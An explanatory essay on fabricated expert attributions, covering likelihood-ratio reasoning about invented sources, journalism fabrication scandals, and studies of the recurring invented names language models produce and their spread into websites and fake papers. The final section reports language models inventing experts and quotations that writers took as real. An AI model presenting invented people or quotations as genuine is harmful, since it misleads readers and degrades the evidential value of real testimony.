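# Fabricated experts in writing about AI, and what language models learn from them

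## What an attribution is worth, and how text reaches a model

An attribution is the part of a text that names who made a claim, such as "according to Dr X of firm Y". An attribution is fabricated if the person or firm does not exist, or if a real one never said or did what the writer reports. People fabricated attributions long before computers, but language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write a plausible expert into an article in seconds. New language models also learn from published articles, so a made-up quotation about AI could in principle pass from a web page into an AI system's answers. Researchers have measured some steps in this process and only inferred others.

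Suppose a trade website runs an article on AI in industry that quotes Dr Maren Oldcastle, chief analyst at the consultancy Tessaly Ridge, as saying, "Sixty-eight per cent of mid-sized manufacturers now run AI agents on the factory floor." (The analyst, the consultancy and the figure are all fictional.) A reader who looks for Oldcastle and Tessaly Ridge finds no staff page, company record or survey.

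If nobody called Maren Oldcastle exists, the article has invented the expert along with the doctorate and job title, and there is nobody to complain about the quotation. If Oldcastle is a real analyst who never said the sentence, the fabrication is harder to expose. A search turns up a genuine career, so a reader would have to find the original interview or ask Oldcastle. An invented project at a real firm causes similar trouble. For example, the article might add that a well-known carmaker cut its downtime by a third with such agents. The lack of any other record of the project proves little, because firms don't publish everything they do.

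Tessaly Ridge may instead be one person without a website, or a firm that has since closed or changed its name. In that case, Oldcastle is an unverifiable source, meaning someone whose existence or credentials an outsider cannot confirm. Calling a source unverifiable describes the result of a search and does not show that anyone made anything up.

In each of these cases, the figure could still be right. A writer might have seen 68% in a decent survey, lost the reference and made up an analyst to cite instead.

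### Why a name counts as evidence

A reader who cannot check the figure has only the fact that someone apparently qualified asserted it. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) treats an expert's opinion like any other evidence. Its strength depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. To apply it, the reader converts the starting probability to odds, multiplies by the ratio, and converts the result back to a probability.

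Suppose the reader first gives the 68% figure a 20% chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 4. A competent analyst would assert it 90% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false. The analyst's assertion multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, which raises them to 3 to 4, or a probability of about 43%.

Suppose instead that the writer invented the analyst. The writer wanted a quotation to go with the figure and would have supplied one whether the figure was right or wrong, so the assertion is equally probable in both cases. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, and the reader should stay at 20%. The probability doesn't fall because an invented expert, unlike a liar, is no more likely to assert the figure when it is wrong. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares two ways of modelling bad sources. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann treat an unreliable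 source as a randomizer, which gives a positive report with the same probability whether the claim is true or false. Erik Olsson's model also allows for a source that consistently lies, and a reader who knew about the lying could learn a lot by believing the opposite. Oldcastle, if invented, is much closer to the randomizer.

Usually the reader doesn't know whether the analyst is real or invented. Suppose half of such sources are invented, and the invented ones assert the figure 90% of the time whether or not it is true. If the figure is true, the reader will see it asserted 90% of the time. If it is false, the rate is 60%, the average of 30% for real analysts and 90% for invented ones. The ratio of the two rates drops to 1.5, and the probability that the figure is true ends up at about 27%.

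The reader should also trust Oldcastle less. In both models that Merdes and colleagues examine, a report changes confidence in the claim and trust in the source together. With the numbers above, the chance that Oldcastle is an invention rises from 50% to about 68%, because the claim looked unlikely at the start and real analysts assert unlikely claims less often than invented ones do.

Failing to find any trace of an analyst also makes it more likely that the analyst was invented, but doesn't prove it. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of invented analysts and 20% of real ones leave no trace. Finding no trace then raises the probability of invention from the starting 50% to about 83%. The quotation now has a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.13, which raises the probability of the claim from 20% to 22%. Unverifiable sources are generally weaker evidence, though they are seldom worthless.

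The case of a real person with invented words needs one more step. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning in forensics, works it out for evidence that arrives through someone else's testimony. What the reader has is a writer's report that Oldcastle made the statement. Let λ be the chance that the writer would print the quotation if Oldcastle had never said it, divided by the chance of printing it if Oldcastle had. The paper calls λ a kind of "lie factor". Assuming that the writer's habits don't depend on whether the figure is true, the likelihood ratio becomes

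(0.9 + 0.1λ) / (0.3 + 0.7λ).

If the writer is scrupulous, λ is 0 and the ratio is 3. The ratio falls to about 2.5 at λ = 0.1 and about 1.5 at λ = 0.5. At λ = 1 the quotation is worthless, however distinguished the real Oldcastle may be.

Invented experts also make the word of honest experts weaker evidence. In the half-invented case, a genuine analyst's word fell from a ratio of 3 to 1.5 for any reader who could not tell the difference. The philosopher Don Fallis made the corresponding argument about faked video in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, and Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, extends it to news and science. Fallis compares the problem to harmless king snakes that share the colouring of venomous coral snakes. The more king snakes there are, the less the colouring indicates whether a snake is dangerous. Harris adds that the fakes must be relevant to the item in question and must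 convince the particular audience. An editor who can ring Tessaly Ridge and speak to Oldcastle recovers most of the ratio of 3.

Harris also asks whether fakes must exist to do this damage, or whether it is enough that someone could easily make them. On the likelihood-ratio account, the damage depends on the reader's estimate of the share of fakes, so easy production matters to the extent that it raises that estimate.

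### Copies and independent voices

If the Oldcastle quotation appears on five websites, the five copies leave the reader at 43%, the same as one copy would. If five real experts had each reached the figure independently, their ratios would multiply to 243 (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3), which would take the reader from 20% to about 98%.

Goldman gives the proof. The joint ratio for two sources is the original source's ratio multiplied by a second ratio, which is the probability that the other source agrees with the original when the claim is true, divided by the probability that it agrees when the claim is false. A site that reprints everything from a news feed agrees in either case, so the second ratio is 1 / 1 and the copy adds no evidence. The same is true if the site picks up 40% of the feed's stories with no regard to their truth, because the second ratio is then 0.4 / 0.4. Goldman calls such a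 source a "non-discriminating reflector".

Different names can hide the same dependence. If one writer makes up five analysts to support one figure, the article appears to contain five independent sources, but their joint ratio is still 1.

Not everyone accepts Goldman's principle in its general form. Coady (2007) argues in *When experts disagree* that the formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption, and gives a qualified defence of going by the number of experts on each side. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* reports an objection from Jennifer Lackey that depends on how the copying happens. In Barnett's example, Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam. If Chad first did a little checking, or at least considered whether Beth was any good at logic, Chad's agreement seems to carry some weight. Lackey and Barnett agree that a blind copy carries no weight.

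The ratio can account for this. If an outlet looks into the Oldcastle figure, and would run it 80% of the time if true and 40% of the time if false, then its running the figure doubles the odds and raises the reader's confidence from 43% to 60%. So the disagreement is over how much checking a reader can assume, which is probably very little for text that sites republish automatically.

Barnett's own proposal is to count two matching opinions as one if an observer who knew the first could have predicted the second with certainty. This can apply even when nobody copied anybody. For example, five real analysts who all took their number from the same survey, and would have repeated whatever it contained, provide about as much evidence as one of them.

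### Two routes from a page to an answer

So far the reader has been a person making calculations. The Oldcastle sentence can reach a language model in two quite different ways, which come from how developers build and run these systems.

A model is a very large network of numerical connection strengths, called weights. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers train the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a corpus, an enormous collection of text drawn largely from the internet. Given "Sixty-eight per cent of mid-sized manufacturers now run AI", the training procedure compares the model's prediction with the token that actually follows and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable next time. The procedure doesn't check whether Oldcastle exists, so it trains the model on a fabricated quotation in the same way as on a genuine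 one.

Finetuning is further training of the finished model on a smaller set of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the field, gives the example of training a general model further on many radiological images. Like pretraining, finetuning changes the weights, but it costs far less, so researchers studying what a model learns from a false claim usually finetune an existing model instead of building a new one.

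After training, the weights stay fixed until the developer updates them. The context, which is the text the model processes as it answers, changes from one conversation to the next and includes the user's question. Many chatbots can search the web and add the pages they find to the context before answering, a step known as retrieval. The article can therefore affect an answer through the weights, if it was in the training text, or through the context, if the system retrieves it.

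AI companies run separate crawlers (programs that visit web pages automatically) for training and for search and live answers. Anthropic, which makes Claude, lists ClaudeBot for collecting content that could go into training, Claude-User for visiting pages when a user asks a question, and a third crawler for improving search results. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, uses GPTBot for training, and OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User for search and live answers. A site owner can block training and still allow search by editing robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers.

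The separation is not complete. If a site allows both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI may use one crawl for both purposes. It also warns that robots.txt may not apply to ChatGPT-User, because a person initiates those visits. Anthropic describes a block on ClaudeBot as a signal about a site's future material. Blocking a crawler on the trade website also doesn't stop it from collecting the same quotation from the four other sites that carry it.

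Text can affect a model through its context within days of publication, and the context includes the whole sentence, with Oldcastle's name and title. A system with web access could look Oldcastle up. Text affects a model through its weights only after a new round of training, but the effect then lasts. By that time the model no longer has the page itself, and it may give the 68% figure without naming an analyst, or name a different one.

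Models respond to the mere presence of an attribution in the context. In *Hearsay or Fact*, Jhang (2026) gave models short everyday scenarios, then added a sentence that made a conclusion more or less likely. The sentence was presented either as something the model had "learned" or as something "someone said". In 13 of 15 model set-ups, the hearsay version moved the model's stated probability 2 to 9 percentage points less than the "learned" version did. An anonymous report should move the probability less, but the test items record only whether the probability should rise or fall, so they cannot show whether the difference was the right size.

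### What "belief" means for a model

A chatbot can state that 68% of manufacturers run AI agents without believing it in the narrower sense that researchers give the word. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) judges how deeply a model believes a claim by whether the model applies it in related tasks, keeps to it under challenge and represents it internally much as it represents true statements. In the paper's experiments, models used false claims that the researchers had placed in the prompt but often abandoned them under pressure. They often kept to the same kinds of claims when they had learned them through synthetic document finetuning, which means finetuning on many machine-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true.

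None of this implies that a model has inner experience. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) treats belief as a tool for predicting outputs, and points out that a sceptic could accept all of its results and still deny that language models hold beliefs. The philosopher David Chalmers says a system has a "quasi-belief" when its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a believer. He deliberately leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are genuine beliefs, as *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing AI consciousness, notes. In this behavioural sense, a model that repeats Oldcastle's figure on request and drops it at the first objection has a weak belief at most. A model has a much stronger belief if it uses the 68% in a market forecast that nobody linked to Oldcastle, and defends the figure when a user objects.

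## Invented sources in journalism before language models

Unlike a reader, an editor can ask the reporter for proof of a quotation from someone like Maren Oldcastle. In the best-known scandals of the decades before language models, editors either didn't ask or accepted the reporter's fabricated proof.

### A source no editor met

On 28 September 1980 the Washington Post ran "Jimmy's World", Janet Cooke's front-page profile of an eight-year-old heroin addict. Cooke had invented the boy. In *The Players* (Green, 1981), the newspaper's ombudsman reconstructed how the article came to be published.

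Cooke's editor, Milton Coleman, told her she could promise the boy's mother anonymity, and he never asked for the mother's name or address. Cooke then wrote him a memo of more than 13 pages that described the plaid sofa, the rubber plant and the boy's Izod shirt, and gave the boy's first name as "Tyrone". Coleman also learned the boy's supposed school and neighbourhood. Nobody used these details to look for the boy. Word spread through the newsroom that Coleman knew who the child was, and editors were still telling doubtful reporters this the following February.

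The Post checked the article for other things. Coleman confirmed with someone who knew about heroin that Cooke had described an injection correctly. The paper's lawyer suggested changing "from Atlanta" to "from the South" and cutting a mention of public housing, so that nobody could trace the family. Bob Woodward, who ran the local news section, saw no danger of libel because the people in the article were anonymous. The promise of secrecy that kept them anonymous also removed the details an outsider could have checked.

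Police searched the city for 17 days and found no such boy, but the mayor said at first that the city knew Jimmy and that he was getting treatment. This reassured the executive editor, Ben Bradlee, and the managing editor, Howard Simons. Woodward took comfort from a doctor's letter that said American cities were full of Jimmys. However, the doctor was writing about other children and could have sent the same letter even if Cooke had never met one.

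False claims on Cooke's résumé led to her exposure after she won a Pulitzer Prize in April 1981. The Toledo Blade, where she had once worked, noticed that the published account of her education didn't match its own information. Vassar College, where she claimed to have earned a degree, had records of her attending for only one year. Post editors then went through her 145 pages of notes for the first time and found no sign of an interview with a child who used heroin. Coleman drove with her to look for the house where she said the child lived, but she couldn't find it, and she confessed that night.

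Bradlee argued that no system can stop a pathological liar, and that a paper that tried to build one would never meet a deadline. Green thought the existing system would have worked if anyone had used it, and concluded that a paper should not run a story if the reporter won't tell an editor who the source is. WNYC's *Janet Cooke's Legacy* quotes a newspaper editorial from the same week that called for much the same rule. Green's view fits the facts better, since one look at the notes or one trip to the house would probably have exposed the fabrication. But his rule needs an addition, because Coleman already had a first name and a school, and these details only made him more confident.

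### Notes written to pass the check

The New Republic, a political magazine in Washington, employed fact-checkers in the 1990s. The journalist Brendan Koerner described the most thorough form of fact-checking on WNYC's *Check Yourself*. A writer submits a list of sources and documents with the article, and the checker phones every source and looks for separate support for what they said. The New Republic was less thorough, and Poynter, a journalism institute, reports that if a writer had notes, the magazine assumed the writer had done the work.

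Rosin (2014), in *Hello, My Name Is Stephen Glass, and I'm Sorry*, recalls that Glass, her former colleague at *The New Republic*, had been head of the magazine's fact-checking department. As a young writer there, he would invent a character, write the article, and then write notes for an interview that had never happened. The checker compared the notes with the article and found that they matched.

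If a detail had no support, Glass offered to phone the source himself and soon came back with a confirmation and some new material. Joseph Landau, one of the checkers, later testified that these calls made him more confident that the checking was working. His testimony appears in *In re Glass* (2014), the Supreme Court of California's ruling on whether Glass could become a lawyer. Glass's notes were so thorough that the checkers thought him unusually accurate. He also left fact-checking to the last minute, so the checkers had to rush and couldn't do it face to face. If a checker wanted to call a source directly, Koerner said, Glass could reply that the person had spoken in secret and would never talk to him again if a checker called.

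Glass's notes had a likelihood ratio of 1 by Goldman's measure, because he would have produced matching notes whether or not anyone had spoken to him. Checking an article against its writer's notes can reveal an honest writer's mistakes, such as a misread number or a garbled quotation, but it can't reveal an invented source if the writer also invented the notes.

Real people sometimes objected to Glass's stories. A representative of the actor Alec Baldwin disputed a claim about autographs, and Glass rejected the complaint in print. When one of Glass's sources challenged another story, Michael Kelly, then the magazine's editor, accused the source of lying and demanded an apology, according to Rosin.

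Stephen Glass's fabrications ended with "Hack Heaven", a May 1998 article. It claimed that a 15-year-old had broken into the databases of Jukt Micronics, a California software firm, and got a job there as a result. Jason Zengerle, the colleague who checked the article, told Poynter that he wished he had pressed Glass instead of taking his word.

Adam Penenberg, who covered technology for the Forbes website, at first assumed that he had missed a real story. *Shattered Glass at The New Republic* (Robertson, 1998) lists the checks he then made. He asked hackers he trusted, and none had heard of the events. He found no trace of Jukt Micronics through a web search, a search for a phone listing under all 15 of California's area codes, or inquiries to a software trade association, the state tax board and the secretary of state's office. He and his colleagues rang police forces, newspapers and radio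 stations in Nevada about anti-hacker broadcasts that Glass had described. They also asked federal agencies about two computer-crime centres in the article and found no evidence that either had existed.

Finding no trace of a software company is stronger evidence that it was invented than finding no trace of a lone analyst. If 95% of invented firms and only 1% of real ones were missing from all those records, a search that found nothing would raise the probability that a firm was invented from 50% to about 99%. For the analyst in the earlier example, where one real person in five left no trace, the probability rose to only 83%.

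Penenberg took his questions to Charles Lane, who had become the magazine's editor. Lane went with Glass to the building in Maryland where hackers had supposedly held a convention, and someone who worked there said there had been none. According to the Supreme Court of California, Glass spent that night making interview notes, business cards, newsletters, a voicemail box and a website for Jukt Micronics, and got his brother to pose as a source. On the court's account, he made the website and voicemail to fool an editor who already doubted him, though people often say, as Koerner did on the radio, that he used them to fool the fact-checkers. Lane fired him within days.

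Even after that, the magazine struggled to establish which parts were false. Its staff spent weeks re-reporting every story, marking true phrases in blue, false ones in red, and those nobody could settle in pencil. The *Los Angeles Times* article "Magazine Apologizes for Fabricated Articles" quotes the magazine's finding that most of the suspect articles were "a blend of fact and fiction". In 1998, Lane counted fabrications in 27 of 42 articles. Years later, Glass testified that all but a handful of the 42 contained fabrications, and Lane learned of four such articles he had never suspected.

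### Reporters who were somewhere else

Jayson Blair of the New York Times wrote mostly about real people, but often from a distance. The Times's inquiry, quoted in Fox News' *New York Times Reporter Committed Journalistic Fraud*, found that his phone and laptop let him hide his location from editors, and that he took details of places he had never visited from archives of articles and photographs. In 2003 a Texas newspaper complained that he had copied its account of a woman whose son had died in Iraq. The Times then examined 73 of his stories and found problems with at least 36, The Independent reported. Earlier, when people questioned two of his scoops about the Washington sniper, nobody at the Times asked him to identify his anonymous sources, according to the journalism magazine AJR.

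Der Spiegel, a German news magazine with dozens of fact-checkers, disclosed in December 2018 that its prize-winning reporter Claas Relotius had invented people and scenes in many articles. The checkers were good at verifying dates, distances and spellings, but rarely contacted the people in an article. Juan Moreno, who shared a byline with Relotius on an article about a militia at the Mexican border, grew suspicious and went to the United States. He spoke to men Relotius claimed to have met, and they had never seen Relotius.

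### Experts who wrote in by email

In all these cases, the reporter did the fabricating. When a source does it instead, an honest reporter with genuine notes can still quote an invented expert.

The Washington Post, the Boston Globe and CNBC all quoted Drew Cloud, a commentator on American student debt. He supposedly ran an independent news site, The Student Loan Report, and he supplied reporters with surveys, including one reporting that a fifth of students had spent loan money on digital currencies. Bauman and Quintana spent more than a week trying to confirm that he existed, as *Drew Cloud Is a Well-Known Expert on Student Loans* (2018) describes. LendEDU, a company that offered student-loan refinancing, then admitted that it had made him up.

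Cloud answered reporters who wrote to him, a test that Glass's characters would have failed. He pitched stories and gave interviews by email, and he often told people who asked for advice to refinance their loans. His biography mentioned his own student loans but no college. When Bauman and Quintana wrote to him, he said he was travelling. The Student Loan Report and LendEDU had never disclosed their connection, but one clue was that both misspelled "meant" as "mean't" in their surveys.

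LendEDU's chief executive called Cloud a pseudonym that several authors shared. Pseudonyms can be legitimate, but they normally stand for a person with the history and interests readers are led to assume. Nobody had Cloud's history, and the company behind his advice had an interest in it because it sold what he recommended.

Ryan Holiday, an American marketing strategist, showed in 2012 that reporters would also quote a real person with no relevant knowledge. He was willing to comment on anything, and answered queries on Help a Reporter Out, a journalist-request service where reporters ask for comment and volunteers or public relations agencies reply. The New York Times quoted him as a collector of vinyl records, and ABC News as an insomniac, though he was neither. Confirming that he was a real person would not have revealed that these claims were false.

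### What each check takes on trust

Newsrooms have several long-standing ways to prevent such failures. Each one tests something and leaves something else to trust.

| Practice | What it tests | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the source | Whether a reader can find the person | That someone looks, and that the person said the words |
| Independent confirmation | Whether a second person or record supports the claim | That the second did not get it from the first |
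| Limits on anonymity | Whether there is a good reason for secrecy | That an editor learns the name and uses it |
| Reading quotations back | Whether the speaker accepts the wording | That the speaker is who they say they are |
| Fact-checking department | Whether the article agrees with notes and documents | That the notes and documents are genuine |
| Published corrections | Whether the claim survives its readers | That someone who knows better complains |

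Professional codes cover parts of this problem. The Society of Professional Journalists, an American body, tells reporters to identify sources clearly and to reserve anonymity for people who risk harm and have information nobody else can supply. The Associated Press, a news agency, requires a manager to know who an anonymous source is, which is close to the rule Green wanted. In Britain, the Editors' Code requires newspapers that subscribe to it to correct significant inaccuracies promptly and with due prominence. The codes don't specify how much a reporter must do to verify that a willing, named expert is genuine. After Blair, the New York Times added a standards editor and a public editor who could recommend corrections, as PBS (2003) reported. *Preserving Our Readers’ Trust* (2005), an internal New York Times report, covered how to use fewer anonymous sources and make fewer errors.

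Reading quotations back is the most disputed of these practices. A writer at The American Prospect defended checking quotations only against notes, arguing that the quotations most worth printing are often things people let slip while rambling in interviews. The writer said speakers would deny these remarks or argue about the context if given a second chance. The writer thought it more important to check that the people exist, because a real person who is misquoted will soon complain to the editor and an invented one can't.

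A checker can confirm that a source exists without giving anyone a veto over the quotations. Koerner's magazine checkers phoned sources to confirm titles and facts but did not necessarily go over the quotations. Such calls would have shown that many of Glass's characters did not exist. Furious letters are a less reliable safeguard. Blair was fabricating quotations and scenes by November 2002, but the complaint that exposed him came the following spring, from another newspaper. When people complained about Glass, the magazine believed him.

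Daily newspapers mostly do without fact-checkers, because a reporter may file only hours before the presses start. Michael Kinsley, another former New Republic editor, observed in a piece reposted as *Are You Completely Bald* (2005) that magazine checkers mainly check facts against newspapers and books. So a checker may approve a claim because a paper with no checkers printed it first. The New Republic had no fact-checkers when Kinsley edited it, partly to save money and partly because he doubted that the errors they caught, such as a wrong first name, mattered much.

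### How copies come to look like support

In 1917 the American journalist H. L. Mencken published a history of the bathtub in a New York newspaper. He wrote that the first bathtub in the United States was installed in Cincinnati in 1842, that doctors denounced it as a danger to health, and that President Millard Fillmore later put one in the White House. Mencken had made it all up as a joke, but other writers repeated it as fact for years.

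One writer takes such a claim from the newspaper, perhaps without saying so. Another cites that writer, and the editor of a reference book cites them both. A writer who looks up the bathtub a few years later finds three respectable publications that agree, but not the newspaper joke behind them. That writer cites the reference book and becomes the fourth source. As with the five websites that carried the Oldcastle quotation, the copies add no evidence, but here readers can't see that they are copies.

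Mencken confessed in 1926 and complained that his made-up history of the bathtub had by then reached medical writing, Congress and standard works of reference. The Boston Herald printed the confession, then ran the original hoax as fact a few weeks later. Readers who missed or forgot the confession could still find the false claims in reference books, which seemed to confirm one another. A magazine checker of the kind Kinsley described would have looked in one of those books and approved the bathtub story.

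Corrections can also arrive late. Harper's, which had also published Glass, did not retract his article until 2015 (Adams, 2015, *17 years later, Harper's retracts story from a serial liar*). The articles that quoted Cloud stayed online after LendEDU removed his name from its own site.

### What a convincing fake used to cost

Nobody knows how common invented sources were. The writer at The American Prospect took Stephen Glass's fame as a sign that serial liars were rare and the checks worked pretty well. David Simon, a former Baltimore Sun reporter, told Poynter that anyone who had worked for long at a large newspaper knew a colleague who "cooked" quotations. The exposed cases don't show which view is right, because their discovery depended so much on luck. Penenberg happened to cover hackers, and Cooke's biography got back to Toledo because she won a prize.

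But fabrication took work. Cooke had two hours of taped interviews with social workers and drug specialists to draw on when she invented Jimmy. Glass filled notebooks, and the radio host who interviewed Koerner said this was more effort than getting the facts right. LendEDU had to run a website, produce surveys and correspond with reporters in Cloud's name.

The risks were also considerable, at least for reporters. Cooke and Blair resigned. Glass settled a libel suit by an anti-drugs organisation and paid between $25,000 and $50,000 in legal expenses. In 2016 he said he had repaid $200,000 to four magazines, according to Poynter's *Stephen Glass* archive. By then California had refused to let him practise law. LendEDU risked its reputation, but Cloud had no career to lose because he was invented.

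Several habits of checking worked only because faking a source took effort. An editor could treat a full notebook as a sign of honest work because few people would take the time to forge one. Similarly, reporters could treat a prompt, knowledgeable email as a sign of an expert, and a working website as a sign of a real organisation. These signs were not proof, but each was more likely to accompany a genuine source than a fake, so its likelihood ratio was somewhat above 1. The ratio falls towards 1 as forging the sign gets easier, and language models have made it very easy.

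A fabricator's effort had much less effect on checks that relied on someone else's records. Vassar's registrar would have given the same answer however well Cooke wrote, and Moreno only had to find the men and ask. These checks took newsroom time, so editors often skipped them. They also have limits, because anyone can register a company for a modest fee. If Glass had registered Jukt Micronics, Penenberg would have had to look beyond the secretary of state's office.

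## Invented experts, quotations and case studies produced with language models

Stephen Glass and Janet Cooke knew that they had made people up, but a language model can produce a fake expert or quotation for a writer who never asked for one. Several writers who used language models thought their quotations were real, and some of them were writing about the dangers of AI.

### Why the same names keep appearing

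A model that makes up a person tends to reuse the same few names, a tendency called its name prior. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) measured it in *The Ghost Couple* by giving sets of 30 prompts to nine versions of Claude, ten versions of OpenAI's GPT and one version of Google's Gemini. One set asked for a single person, such as a made-up AI researcher or a scientist quoted in a news article about gene therapy, another for two people, and another for three. Only some of the GPT versions received the prompts for two people, and none received those for three.

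Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) named a single expert Elena Vasquez in 66% of replies, and often added Marcus Chen when the prompt asked for two people. Gemini 2.5 Flash used the name Aris Thorne in up to 93% of replies and paired it with Lena Petrova in up to 37%. GPT's most common name, Elara Voss, appeared in at most 23% of replies and was not regularly paired with another name.

The rates for Claude, in order of release, were as follows.

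| Claude version | Vasquez, when asked for one person | Vasquez, when asked for two | Chen, when asked for two | Both names together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 66% | 60% | 30% | 23% |
| Opus 4 | 30% | 37% | 27% | 20% |
| Opus 4.1 | 16% | 23% | 20% | 13% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 27% | 23% | 10% |
| Opus 4.5 | 30% | 13% | 10% | 3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 23% | 13% | 3% | 3% |
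| Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 10% | 7% | 3% | 3% |

Brzozowski and Chung conclude that Anthropic actively suppressed the names from one release to the next. The names did become less common, but the table can't show whether anyone intended this, because new training data could have had the same effect. The decline was also uneven. When the prompt asked for one person, Vasquez fell to 6% in Sonnet 4.5 but was back at 30% in Opus 4.5.

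Some of this movement is probably noise, because there were only 30 prompts. A name that appears in 20 of 30 replies could have a true rate of about 49% to 81%, and one that appears in two could have a true rate of about 2% to 21%. The gap between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.6 is too large to be chance, but many of the smaller differences may be. The paper also gives Sonnet 4's peak as 67% in one place and 73% in another. The 67% is 20 out of 30, rounded, but the 73% doesn't match either table.

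The paper describes the two names as a couple that appears together far more often than chance would predict. For Sonnet 4, the evidence is weak. Vasquez appeared in 60% of its two-person replies and Chen in 30%, so if the names were unconnected, they would have appeared together in 18% of those replies, and they did in 23%. Across all nine versions, the names appeared together in 26 replies, compared with about 13 expected by the same calculation. Some of the excess could come from the prompts, since a request for a thriller's opening chapter may produce different characters from a request for two names and their fields.

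The same names recur because of how language models generate text. After words such as "a researcher named Dr", the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. If "Elena" is likely, and "Vasquez" is likely after "Elena", the full name will be common. A model normally starts each conversation from the same weights, with no record of the names it used in other conversations, so it can't avoid a name because it has already used it. If a thousand users ask for an expert, a name with a probability of 66% will turn up about 660 times.

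The reason one name becomes so much more likely than the rest is less clear. After pretraining, developers usually train a model further on people's judgements of its answers, and people tend to prefer what is familiar. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites several studies in which this training reduced the variety of a model's output. It also cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a model's habit of writing about lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in the data its developers used after pretraining. Brzozowski and Chung offer no such source for the name Elena Vasquez.

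Banning the names that models use most doesn't solve the problem. Mozo Quesada and colleagues generated 44,782 stories with 20 models and measured how often two randomly chosen characters shared a first name. With ordinary prompts, the average was 7.3%. When the researchers banned the most common names, the models began repeating other names, and the share of names found among real people fell by more than half. A procedure that counted the names already used and favoured rarer ones cut the average to 0.4%.

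Those experiments covered fiction, but Claude's record looks similar. The name it used most often was once Elena Rodriguez, which researchers first recovered from the weights of finetuned models. Vasquez then replaced Rodriguez, and Priya replaced Elena in some later replies, so an editor who keeps a list of suspicious names will have to keep updating it.

### From team pages to the scholarly record

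Brzozowski and Chung next searched the web for these names. Their searches for the Claude pair returned 515 addresses, 460 of which had both names in the title or description. Many of the searches were for both names, so the count doesn't measure how common the pair is on the web.

The individual pages are better evidence. A Spanish-language site about volcanoes lists on its team Dr Elena Vasquez, described as having spent three months on the rim of Nyiragongo, and Dr Marcus Chen, described as a veteran of eleven eruptions. A therapy practice in Toronto listed Vasquez as a social worker and used stock photographs as its staff portraits. A cybersecurity company published customer testimonials from both Vasquez and Chen. Some website templates include a testimonial from Vasquez, so a site owner can publish the name without using a language model.

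404 Media's *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* adds cases with higher stakes. Research Gold, a company that named Elena Vasquez as its founder and lead methodologist, offered AI-generated medical research that it claimed was the work of humans. In January 2026, after US Border Patrol agents killed a nurse, a false rumour appeared on Facebook that he had lost his job for misconduct, attributed to "executive director Dr. Elena Vasquez".

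The largest collection of papers was on Zenodo, a research repository run by CERN, the European physics laboratory. Anyone with a free account can upload a paper there and get a DOI, a permanent identifier that databases use to find and link publications. Brzozowski and Chung searched for two journal titles they had seen beside invented authors, the *Journal of Functional Materials* and the *Journal of Computer Engineering*, and found 1,655 papers with Zenodo DOIs. Neither journal appears in Crossref, a register of scholarly publications. Two websites publish papers under these titles, but they use serial numbers that belong to other publications, such as a genuine Chinese journal.

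Whoever uploaded the papers entered publication dates between 2020 and 2023. DataCite, the organisation that registers Zenodo's DOIs, automatically records the time of registration, which was March or April 2026 for 99% of the papers. A late upload isn't suspicious in itself, because researchers often deposit old papers, but they normally link to the publisher's version, and none of the 1,655 records did. The paper's monthly counts, 991 for March and 666 for April, add up to two more than the total, so the 99% is the safer figure.

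Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers, although the search had not used that name. The name was also a favourite in the prompt tests, but it accounts for under 5% of the papers. Liam Chen had 74, and none of the other most frequent authors was a favourite in the tests. The most likely explanation is that someone ran an automated process that took at least some of its author names from a language model.

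These papers had not spread far. By May 2026, Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research, had indexed none of them, and the real papers they cited did not yet list them among their citations. They could still mislead anyone who takes a DOI as a sign of peer review, since a DOI shows only that someone registered the document.

Brzozowski and Chung measured change over time on ResearchGate, a networking site for academics. They counted pages on which two of the favourite surnames appeared together, and compared them with pages for pairs of similar surnames that models don't favour. The comparison pairs stayed between 2 and 11 pages a month, while the favourites reached 62 in April 2026. All six favourite surnames began appearing more often in December 2025, although they came from three companies' models. That timing suggests the increase came from people producing papers with several models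 at once, rather than from the release of any one model.

Plenty of real people are called Elena Vasquez or Marcus Chen, so such a name is a good reason to check whether an expert exists but not enough to conclude that the expert was invented. Brzozowski and Chung looked for someone with the right name, field and employer, and they accept that some names on their list may belong to real researchers. Suppose one in 100 invented experts is called Elena Vasquez, compared with one in 50,000 real experts. The name then multiplies the odds that an expert is invented by 500. But if only one in 1,000 experts is invented, an expert called Elena Vasquez has just a 33% chance of being invented.

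Nearly all the prompts in *The Ghost Couple* openly asked for someone fictional, so the tests show which names a model uses when it invents a person, but not how often it invents one when a writer wants a real person.

An employer can often settle whether an expert exists. In June 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, found that a site called News-USA Today had quoted five EFF staff members who did not exist in two months of articles: Sarah Chen, Javier Morales, Caitlin Chin, Emma Rodriguez and Mikko Kopponen. Techdirt reprinted EFF's post with links to the articles, whose subjects included a man missing in Japan and a 3D model of a character. EFF tried to contact the site and got no answer. On 9 June the site quoted another invented person, Jared Cohen, as EFF's executive director.

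Claude repeatedly uses the name Sarah Chen, which appeared in 13% of Haiku 4.5's replies to requests for one person. This is weak evidence of which software, if any, produced the articles. The foundation left open whether the site used AI. Public relations agencies have also supplied reporters with experts whom nobody can trace.

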